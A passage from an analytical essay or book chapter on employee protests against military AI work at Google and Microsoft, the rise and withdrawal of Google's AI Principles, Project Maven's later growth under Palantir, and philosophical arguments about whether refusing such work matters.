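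They record few outcomes. For seven of the actions, their chapter and the other accounts already cited supply one.

| Action | People taking part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff letter on Maven, 2018 | about 5,000 | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google engineers' refusal to build the air gap, 2018 | 9 | Google postponed the feature |
| Academics' boycott of KAIST, 2018 | 50 | KAIST said it would not work on autonomous weapons |
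| Microsoft staff letter against bidding for JEDI, 2018 | unknown | Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in 2019 |
| Microsoft staff letter on army headsets, 2019 | 290 | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Researchers' letter on Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police, 2019 | 45 | Amazon suspended police use in June 2020 |
| Microsoft staff email on its Seattle police contract, 2020 | 250 | Microsoft ignored the demand but restricted its facial recognition software |

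Nine engineers and 50 academics got most of what they wanted, while 290 Microsoft employees got nothing, so group size alone doesn't predict these results. The two smaller groups were withholding something the other side needed. Amazon gave way more than a year after the researchers' letter, during the mass protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The letter was part of a years-long campaign.

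### Dragonfly and the army headsets

Two other disputes from the same period help separate the possible causes of Google's retreat. In August 2018, two months after Greene's announcement, the press revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly developing for China. Employees again wrote an open letter. According to Belfield, two of them warned colleagues that organising against "the latest dubious project" could not be the only safeguard, and called that approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project.

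Staff pressure seems to have worked against Dragonfly even though China's search market was potentially worth far more to Google than Maven. But Mike Pence, then vice president, had also publicly called on Google to end Dragonfly, and senators of both parties were hostile to it. In the Maven dispute, by contrast, the government was the customer. Dragonfly therefore shows that Google would drop a valuable project under combined pressure from its staff and Washington, but not whether staff pressure alone would have been enough.

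In February 2019, Microsoft employees circulated a letter demanding that executives cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with a version of the HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view. They objected that the army wanted the headsets to "increase lethality". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count 290 signatures, about 0.2 per cent of a workforce of more than 130,000. On the assumptions used above, Microsoft stood to make about $96 million, so a third of the signatories would have had to resign to offset that profit. The company went ahead, and in 2021 the army signed a production agreement for the headsets worth up to about $22 billion.

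Microsoft's managers had also publicly defended working with the Pentagon before staff objected to the headsets. When the company announced its bid for JEDI in 2018, its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft owed its support to the people who defend the country, and that by taking part it could influence how the military used new technology. Staff who objected to the headsets were therefore challenging a stated policy, whereas Google's managers had defended Maven only after staff discovered it.

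### Why Google gave way

Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for relying on industry-wide conditions, because such conditions cannot explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. Microsoft hired from much the same pool of engineers as Google but did not back down when its staff objected. Any explanation of Google's retreat must therefore involve a difference between the two companies or the two contracts.

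The most obvious difference is the value of the contracts. Maven was worth $9 million or $15 million and the headsets $479 million, a gap large enough to reverse the result of the calculation above. But Maven's low value shows only that Google could afford to give it up. Keeping it was also cheap until the staff made it expensive, and managers wanted it for what it might lead to. Google did drop out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, but it may not have sacrificed much, because its chances were poor without the higher security certificate.

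Google's consumer brand is another possible explanation, and Greene's reported remark that the backlash had been terrible for the company supports it. Microsoft also sells to the public, but it earns a lot from businesses and governments, which are unlikely to stop buying its software over an army contract. But the brand doesn't explain the timing, since Google held out for almost three months after the story broke, while the protest inside the company grew.

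Press coverage probably mattered mostly because it threatened the brand. It cannot have been enough on its own, since every action in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's collection reached the press, including the ones that failed. It also wasn't always necessary, because Hölzle agreed to postpone the air gap before any newspaper had reported the engineers' refusal.

That concession points to recruitment and retention. Boag and colleagues quote the journalist Peter Kafka, who wrote that technology companies "live and die on their ability to recruit and retain top talent". They think fear of losing recruits helped some of the early open letters succeed. Google had specific reasons for that fear, including a departing employee who would no longer recommend the company and a protest letter signed by academics who train the people it hires. Microsoft needed talent just as badly, but a letter signed by 0.2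 per cent of its staff was weak evidence that it would lose any.

The explanation that fits best is that Google could afford to lose the contract, and that enough employees objected, including senior ones, to make managers worry about who would leave next. Google's brand added to that worry. Three disputes at two companies are too few to tell how much each factor contributed, and Google's executives have never published their reasoning.

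### How united AI staff are

A threat to leave is stronger when more staff share it, and surveys suggest that AI staff agree about some kinds of military work and are divided about the rest. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 per cent on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 per cent on military logistics.

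Respondents who opposed each kind of work also said what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid the project, and 42 per cent (31 per cent of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found much less resistance. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses (4 per cent). When asked in general terms about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 per cent of respondents were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield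 ones. Respondents who had already worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than those who had not, but it is unclear whether the work changed their minds or whether they chose it because they were already willing.

Much of the gap between these surveys comes from the questions. Zhang and colleagues asked about weapons that kill without a human decision, while Aiken and colleagues asked about any project the Pentagon might pay for, which could include payroll software. The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in many countries, and those at universities, where refusing military work carries less risk, were more likely to reply.

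A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had similar results. According to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, and at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET, comparing this survey with its own, reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, while most were comfortable with many other military uses. Only 1.1 per cent of the people RAND approached replied. The Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* shows that two Pentagon offices paid for the study, which may have led some critics of the military to decline to take part.

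CSET adds that being comfortable with a use of AI is different from being willing to work on it. People who say they would resign may also not do so. Nearly a third of Zhang and colleagues' respondents said they would leave or threaten to leave over autonomous weapons, and about a dozen Google employees left over Maven. The comparison is loose because Maven analysed video, so it was closer to the surveillance work that far fewer researchers strongly opposed.

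Even so, 59 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' respondents supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, and only 9 per cent opposed it. Evidently more people sympathise with refusal than take part in it, which matters to an employer trying to reassign work that others have declined. The 40 per cent or so who told CSET they were neutral might accept the work, or they might turn it down out of respect for the colleague who refused first. No one has surveyed them about this.

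## The promise in Google's AI Principles and its withdrawal

On 7 June 2018, six days after Diane Greene told Google's cloud division that the company would not renew Maven, Sundar Pichai published the principles she had promised. The staff letter had asked for a policy that Google would "draft, publicize and enforce", and the post met the first two demands. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. Pichai told staff he hoped they would stand "the test of time", according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. The principles included a ban on AI for weapons, which Google withdrew six years and eight months later.

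### What Google ruled out

Most of the post set out seven objectives. Under the first six, AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, undergo safety testing, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. Under the seventh, Google would judge likely uses of its technology by their main purpose, their scale, whether the technology was unique, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one. Maven would have done badly on the last criterion, because Google's engineers had been adapting software for a single military customer.

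Google then listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy. The first was technology likely to cause "overall harm", although Google could go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The third was technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and the fourth was technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

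Directly below the list, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more work of this sort. The staff letter had demanded a pledge that covered contractors and included the word "ever", and Google's did neither. The pledge was also limited to injury, which leaves out much of what an army does in a war. Kelleher (2018) reported the news the same evening under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. By April 2024, Google had given itself room to retreat, with a sentence on its *Our Principles* page that was not in the 2018 post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

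### Two readings of the weapons clause

Suppose that Google had to decide whether the weapons clause allowed software like Maven's drone-video detector.

A reader who thinks the clause allows it can rely on the word "principal". If the military ran 1,000 hours of video through the software and 10 of those hours led to a strike, injury would account for one per cent of the use. The other 990 hours might help it map roads, watch its own bases or establish that nothing is happening. The reader can also rely on the word "directly", because an analyst, a commander and a pilot all make decisions between the software's output and anyone's death.

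The clause can be read as forbidding the software, because "implementation" covers what the customer does with it as well as what its makers intended. On this reading, if the military films 1,000 hours in order to find the 10, the strikes are the purpose and the other hours are spent searching. Software that finds a truck that a drone then hits would also have directly facilitated the strike, however many people approved the strike first.

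Neither reader is mistaken. They disagree about whether to count the hours or ask what the hours are for, and about whether a human decision breaks the link between a supplier and a death. Greene and her staff had argued over the same questions that spring, and the clause did not settle them, since each side could cite its wording. Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) reproduces a comment in which Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at the university, raised the same question about technology that military users repurpose.

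The surveillance clause is similarly open to interpretation. Most countries have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but the US government has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory. The law of war also expects commanders to verify their targets, which they can do with drone video. One reader could therefore conclude that no accepted norm forbids filming a town in a war zone, and another that filming everyone in it for months violates the covenant.

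The list also applied only to AI, so even on the stricter reading Google could let Maven's next supplier use its ordinary cloud servers.

### Who decided

Google's own staff decided how to interpret the principles. In December 2018 Kent Walker, the senior vice president, described three levels of review. A team that included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Walker said that Google had carried out more than 100 reviews and had held back a few products, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

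The reviews evidently affected some decisions, but the power to block a contested project lay with executives who were also responsible for the company's revenue. The published principles did not give employees a vote on these decisions or let outsiders appeal them.

Google publicly cited the principles when it withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract on 8 October 2018, as Nix (2018) reported in *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a spokesperson who said that Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked.

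Google's chances were therefore poor in any case. The spokesperson also said that Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened it to several suppliers, which sounds more like a commercial complaint than an ethical one. It may have been both, since a company supplying only part of a contract can choose the parts it finds acceptable. Edwards (2018) reports that Aileen Black, who had negotiated the Maven deal, repeated the ethical reason to a trade publication but added that Google was "heavily pursuing" government contracts with more than one cloud supplier. The withdrawal is weak evidence that the principles could stop a contract Google expected to win. It does show that in 2018 Google was willing to treat uncertainty about military use as a reason to decline.

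In late March 2019 Google also announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. Staff objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, and on 4 April, little more than a week after the announcement, Google dissolved the council. *Google's principles on AI* (2019), a commentary written two months later, calls it an "ethics board disaster".

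The council would have had only an advisory role, with no veto. But its members would have known something about Google's decisions without depending on Google for their careers, and no such group monitored Google's adherence to the principles afterwards. The staff had wanted one member replaced, but Google ended the council, and the review process became internal again.

### The DeepMind letter of 2024

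Google resumed bidding for military contracts while the 2018 list was still in force. Engadget dates the return to 2021, when Google made a reportedly "aggressive" bid for the Pentagon's next large cloud contract. Google could defend such cloud services under the principles, which had never ruled out military customers, but employees who had taken them as a promise to stay out of war were bound to disagree.

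Many of these employees worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff said that involvement with military organisations went against the laboratory's mission and Google's AI Principles. TIME reported on the letter that August. The letter linked to reports about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the signatories wrote that their concern was not the geopolitics of any particular conflict. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to prevent such use in future.

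Google answered that it complied with its principles and that the Israeli contract was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory called this "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of use. Her assurance about weapons and surveillance covered only DeepMind, while the letter was about what another division sold. Several employees also told TIME that the company had limited insight into how governments used its cloud, which made it doubtful that Google could enforce those terms.

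Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. About 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff had signed it, roughly the same proportion as signed the Maven letter across Google, so the share of staff objecting cannot explain the different result. The difference in publicity probably matters more, since the Maven letter reached the press almost immediately, while the DeepMind letter stayed inside the company for three months.

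The other difference is what the staff could withhold. The engineers who refused to build the air gap withheld one feature that military customers needed. DeepMind's researchers were improving general models that Google's cloud division sold to everyone, so they could keep their work from armies only by not working on the models at all. Speaking about military contracts, one DeepMind employee told TIME, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

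### The February 2025 revision

The signatories had at least been able to quote the principles against their employer. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the entire list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced an update to the principles in Google's *Responsible AI* post but did not mention what the company had removed. The Washington Post noticed the change. According to Engadget, the old version was still on the website at the end of January.

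Google's *Our AI Principles* now has three headings: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". Google did not treat the four exclusions all the same way.

| Excluded in 2018 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm, subject to a weighing of benefits and risks | The weighing remains, as a general rule for all development |
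| Weapons and other technology mainly for injuring people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" those principles |

To explain the change, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

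The argument about general-purpose technology has some force, because a clause about principal purpose would have become hard to apply to a model that drafts emails, writes software and summarises intelligence reports. But Google could have replaced the clause with a rule about uses, such as a ban on letting customers use its models to select human targets. The same difficulty meant that the weapons clause constrained Google less than it once had, which is a poor reason for deleting it. Competition between countries is a better explanation, but it is a reason to sell to democratic armed forces and not a basis for deciding which of their requests to refuse.

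Google also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology, but it did not say which would make approval more likely. If general tools are easier to approve, as the 2018 criteria suggest, then so is the company's most capable product, a general model.

An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but Google has not said that politics played a part. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned of a "race to the bottom" and argued that military AI relying on faulty data would put civilians at greater risk and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. It pointed out that under the United Nations'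 guiding principles on business, companies should respect human rights in all their products. Those principles are also voluntary, so they could not replace the protection Google had withdrawn.

### Whether the principles changed

Hassabis denied that anything important had changed. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said at a summit in Paris the following week (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In April he went further, saying, "Nothing's changed about our principles" (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025). He said the fundamental requirement had always been that the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He added that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted.

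Google took the same position in 2026. At a DeepMind staff meeting in January, its vice president for global affairs, Tom Lue, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*. Claw Times, relaying Business Insider's report of the meeting, adds that Lue described a "robust process" for checking such work against the AI Principles and called the balance of benefits and risks its "north star". The company's annual report on responsible AI, published in February, described the principles themselves as a north star, as PC Gamer noted. In October, after staff resigned over military contracts, a spokesperson said Google followed a consistent review process that included the principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Andreas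 Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned, called that oversight "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis himself announced the update that removed the prohibitions. Turner argues that the two statements cannot both be true.

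Hassabis is right that the weighing test is old. It appears in the 2018 text, in both the objective about benefiting society and the clause on overall harm. But the 2018 clauses on weapons and surveillance had no such test, so Google would have had to refuse to build a weapon even if it was convinced that the weapon would do more good than harm. The current wording allows Google to build one if it reaches that conclusion. Turner is therefore right about the text, and the change is substantive.

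Google's conduct is harder to judge. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) says the decision followed an internal ethics review. Evidently, reviewers could still help stop a project even without a written ban. Google's official reason, however, was a lack of "resourcing", whereas it had openly cited its principles when it left the JEDI competition. When a company attributes an ethical refusal to a lack of resources, it sets no precedent that employees or customers can hold it to.

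Two months later, Google signed a contract for classified work that gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In 2018, Google had said it could not accept the JEDI contract without assurance about how the Pentagon would use its technology.

### What makes a written promise bind

A company keeps a promise when breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. In June 2018, thousands of employees and much of the press were watching Google, and the business it gave up was small. By 2025, military contracts were worth more, and staff had not forced a similar concession in years. The principles had not replaced that pressure with any other penalty for breaking the promise.

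Google's promise could have been binding if someone else had held a legal right to enforce it. Google published the principles as a statement of its own policy, so employees and customers had no contract to sue on. American regulators can treat a company's false public claims as deceptive, but a company that changes its policy before acting against the old one has a ready defence.

DeepMind's history shows that even a contract may not be enough, because enforcing it takes someone whose position does not depend on the company that made the promise. According to Turner, Hassabis has said that the 2014 acquisition agreement barred military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind's founders were best placed to insist on that, but they became Google employees when they sold. An independent ethics board met only once, and Google replaced it with the AI Principles, which had exceptions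 that the original promise lacked. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy.

Hassabis came to a different conclusion from the same history. By Turner's account, Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but later decided to build trust within Google and have a say when safety questions arose. A reasonable case for this is that a rule written in 2018 may set the wrong limits for the technology and wars of 2026. Turner replies that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limits in the classified contract. Turner concedes that he may underrate what Hassabis prevented, but nobody outside the company can check. He would rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually on legislation.

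Smaller procedural rules would also have helped Google's staff in 2025. Employees could contest Maven because the contract still had a year to run when they learned of it, and because they could demand a specific decision. The 2018 principles did not require Google to give notice of changes, consult anyone about them or publish its reasons. If Google had promised to announce any deletion 90 days in advance, its staff and critics could have organised while executives might still have changed their minds.

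## Whether refusal stops the work

Google's departure did not end Project Maven. After the contract ran out in March 2019, the Pentagon kept using the software that Google's engineers had written. Seven years later, a much larger system that grew out of the programme was helping American forces choose targets in a war with Iran. Most of what outsiders know about the years between comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews. The Pentagon classifies the programme's budget, so outsiders cannot check her account against full official records.

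### Maven after Google

Manson told The Wire China that a startup called Xnor.ai took over Google's algorithms and kept them running. Xnor.ai was probably the unnamed company that Kent Walker had said would take on the work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied the programme with AI models.

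Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted more from Google than object detection. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Cukor first tried to recruit DeepMind, which did not reply, and then Google Brain, another Google research group, before he settled for the cloud division. He hoped the division would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map on which an officer could click on a detected object and get its coordinates. When Google decided not to renew the contract, he flew to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and asked it to build the map instead.

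Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse data and saw the display as decoration. It developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. Manson believes Cukor always expected Palantir to win. The pilot became Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons to use against them.

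The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces, calling them "points of interest" rather than "targets". According to Kraus, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) repeats a claim that about 20 people in the corps could match the output of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the Iraq war.

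The contracts grew as the military used Maven more. On 29 May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir up to $480 million over five years, having solicited one bid and received one, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024). That September Palantir won a separate $99.8 million contract to extend access to all the armed services, GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024) reported. A year after the first award, the Pentagon raised that contract's spending limit by $795 million to nearly $1.3 billion. The government had committed far less than the limit by September 2025. *W911QX24D0012*, the contract's page in the HigherGov procurement database, gives two totals, $293 million and $329 million. Even the lower one is nearly twenty times the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected from Maven.

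The number of users is less certain for the early years. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025) quotes the admiral then in charge of part of the programme as saying in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. Palantir's chief technology officer had told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, which doesn't fit the admiral's figures unless the officer was counting everyone with an account. A Pentagon official later told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

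At the same conference Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley was promoting the system, and Manson has cautioned that the speed of the first day's strikes was not necessarily due to AI. She pointed out in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in the war despite hitting so many targets.

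Maven is now established in the Pentagon. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September, which gives it its own budget line instead of experimental funding. He also moved oversight to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of future contracts, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO has a version, and in November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for another, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026).

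### What Google's exit changed

Google's exit had its clearest effect on who did the work. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the programme "brought Palantir back to life". The staff who forced Google out therefore unintentionally helped a company with far fewer reservations about war become a major military contractor. Some officials now worry that the Pentagon depends too heavily on it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the risk of such a supplier raising its prices or no longer improving its product. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, considers this a longer-lasting problem for the department than a contractor with scruples.

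The one direct claim that Google's exit caused harmful delay comes from a member of the Maven team. During the American withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and the team member later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the effort to apply AI to drone video.

Google's resistance may have delayed Project Maven by some months while Cukor found another company to build his map, but nobody has published an estimate. Google's engineers worked until the end of their contract, and the company's algorithms stayed in use afterwards. Apple stopped Xnor.ai's work a year later for its own reasons, which Manson does not trace to the protest. Many other things also delayed Maven. The first version flickered so badly on screen that special operations troops in Somalia disconnected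 it, and its detections were wrong more than half the time even after the troops began to find it useful. The team had to fit the software to older military computers and get it through security checks, and Indo-Pacific Command took years to adopt it.

There is even less evidence on cost and quality. The single bid in 2024 suggests that Palantir faced little competition by then, which often raises prices, but there is no public comparison with what Google would have charged. No one has compared the companies' software either. Manson reports that the accuracy of algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, and that they could not recognise tanks in Ukraine's snow. Engineers had to retrain them on new images, and Google's engineers would have faced the same problem.

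The Pentagon wrote ethical principles for its use of AI after the protest. Its Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, began consulting on them in the summer of 2018, and the department adopted five in February 2020. They require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which means among other things that people must exercise appropriate judgement over it and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The timing suggests that the protest had some influence, but the department had already issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and might have written AI principles anyway.

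The principles also did not rule out any type of system, so the protesters got little of what they wanted. Manson found that Maven's founders had always had targeting in mind, although for several years they avoided the word even in internal discussions. In 2023 and 2024 she counted six points where a person took part in the process leading to a strike. With Maven, computers were taking over three of these, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor, but a commander still made the final decision.

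### If I don't, someone else will

An engineer at Google in 2018 might have thought the drone project was wrong but expected another company to take it over. She might have reasoned that refusing would make no difference to anyone under the drones, so she could take part with a clear conscience. This substitution argument relies on a prediction that someone else will do the same work equally well and equally soon, and on a moral assumption that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

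The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He took it seriously because he thought that consequences mattered and that it was hard to defend a refusal on the basis of consequences it didn't change. But he argued that people who reason this way often overlook the side effects of what they do, such as the example they set for others.

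Glover also attacked the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to count. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager notices any one theft, yet they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. By the same reasoning, the small size of each share wouldn't excuse a thousand engineers who each write a thousandth of a targeting system.

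The prediction was partly right, since others did the work and the programme grew. But the work was not the same, because Palantir built something that Google's cloud division had not yet built and might have built differently. Whether the substitute is worse can matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to refuse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who cares only about outcomes should tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply believes.

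Palantir resembles George's rival. Even Cukor, who admires the company, told Manson that he found some of its chief executive's public remarks about killing unfortunate. So a Google engineer might have stayed on Maven hoping to make it more careful. She could have expected to make only a modest difference, because suppliers cannot see everything the military does with their software on classified networks. An engineer also has to be willing to do the work to influence it, which gives her less leverage over her managers.

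The prediction also becomes less reliable as more people refuse. Suppose ten companies can build a system, and staff at each decide to take part because the other nine would do it anyway. Each group is right about the other nine, but the system exists only because all ten reasoned this way. If staff at nine companies refuse, the tenth is no longer replaceable. In 2018 the pool of companies was large enough for the Pentagon to lose Google, and later Xnor.ai, and carry on.

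Critics of refusal sometimes combine the substitution argument with the claim that refusing leads to deaths, as the LinkedIn post did. It is hard to fully accept both. If another company would have built Maven just as well and just as soon, Google's exit led to no additional deaths in Kabul. If the exit delayed better software, then refusal made a difference, and it delayed the strikes the software assisted as well as its lifesaving uses. The dispute would then be about whether the delay did more good than harm.

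### Complicity and cost

The protesters could reject the moral assumption too. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a wrong done by others are accountable for it, whether or not their own part makes a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew affected the result much, though every crew took part in destroying the city.

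Kutz's principle distinguishes two groups that a test of consequences might treat alike. Thousands of programmers contributed to TensorFlow, the free library that Google's Maven team used, and the Pentagon could have downloaded their code without their knowing it would be used for drones. Google's engineers at Beale Air Force Base knew they were working for the Pentagon and adapted their product to its needs. They took part in the project in a way the other programmers did not, even if neither group was essential to it. The employees who signed the staff letter made the same point when they rejected outsourcing moral responsibility.

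But complicity only gives someone a reason to stay out of a project that is wrong, so it cannot settle whether Maven was wrong. It also doesn't help the people hit by a strike. Glover discussed the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's resolve that lies might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover declined to treat this as a rule that overrides consequences, which makes sense, since a person can follow it while the harm continues unchanged. If Laura Nolan thought Maven was wrong, she had good reason to leave Google whether or not her departure restrained the Pentagon.

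The case for refusal as a restraint depends instead on cost. A buyer goes ahead with a project when its value *V* exceeds its cost *C*. If refusals add an amount *k* to the cost, through delay, higher pay or a less capable supplier, they stop the project when

*V* − *C* < *k*

Suppose the Pentagon is considering ten projects. The first is worth $1 million more than it costs, the second $2 million more, and so on up to $10 million. If refusals add $3.5 million to the cost of each, the Pentagon drops the first three and goes ahead with the other seven. An observer who looks only at one of those seven will conclude that refusal achieved nothing, although it made that project more expensive too.

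Maven was likely to be among the seven. The deputy secretary had founded it, the military had far more video than it could watch, and the department was later willing to commit more than a billion dollars. Refusal is more likely to stop projects with less support, but there is little record of those failures because officials rarely announce what they decided not to attempt. Maven therefore shows that a refusal at one company can't stop a programme that the Pentagon badly wants, but it is much weaker evidence about projects that officials want only a little.

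### The case for working with the military

Some critics think Google's employees should not have wanted to stop Maven. Robert Work, who founded Maven before leaving the Pentagon, said in June 2018 that Google had created a moral hazard by running an AI research centre in China while its employees objected to helping their own country's military. He expected the Chinese military to use whatever the centre produced. He added that software that might contribute to a strike might also save soldiers and civilians from attack.

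The charge of inconsistency fits Google's managers better than its staff, who protested against the censored search engine for China two months later. Work's point about saving lives is more serious. Manson reports that during a live American raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes that the human analysts had all missed. A member of the Maven team who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 told her that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Software could prevent deaths by detecting a child near a target, or a friendly vehicle, that a tired analyst would miss.

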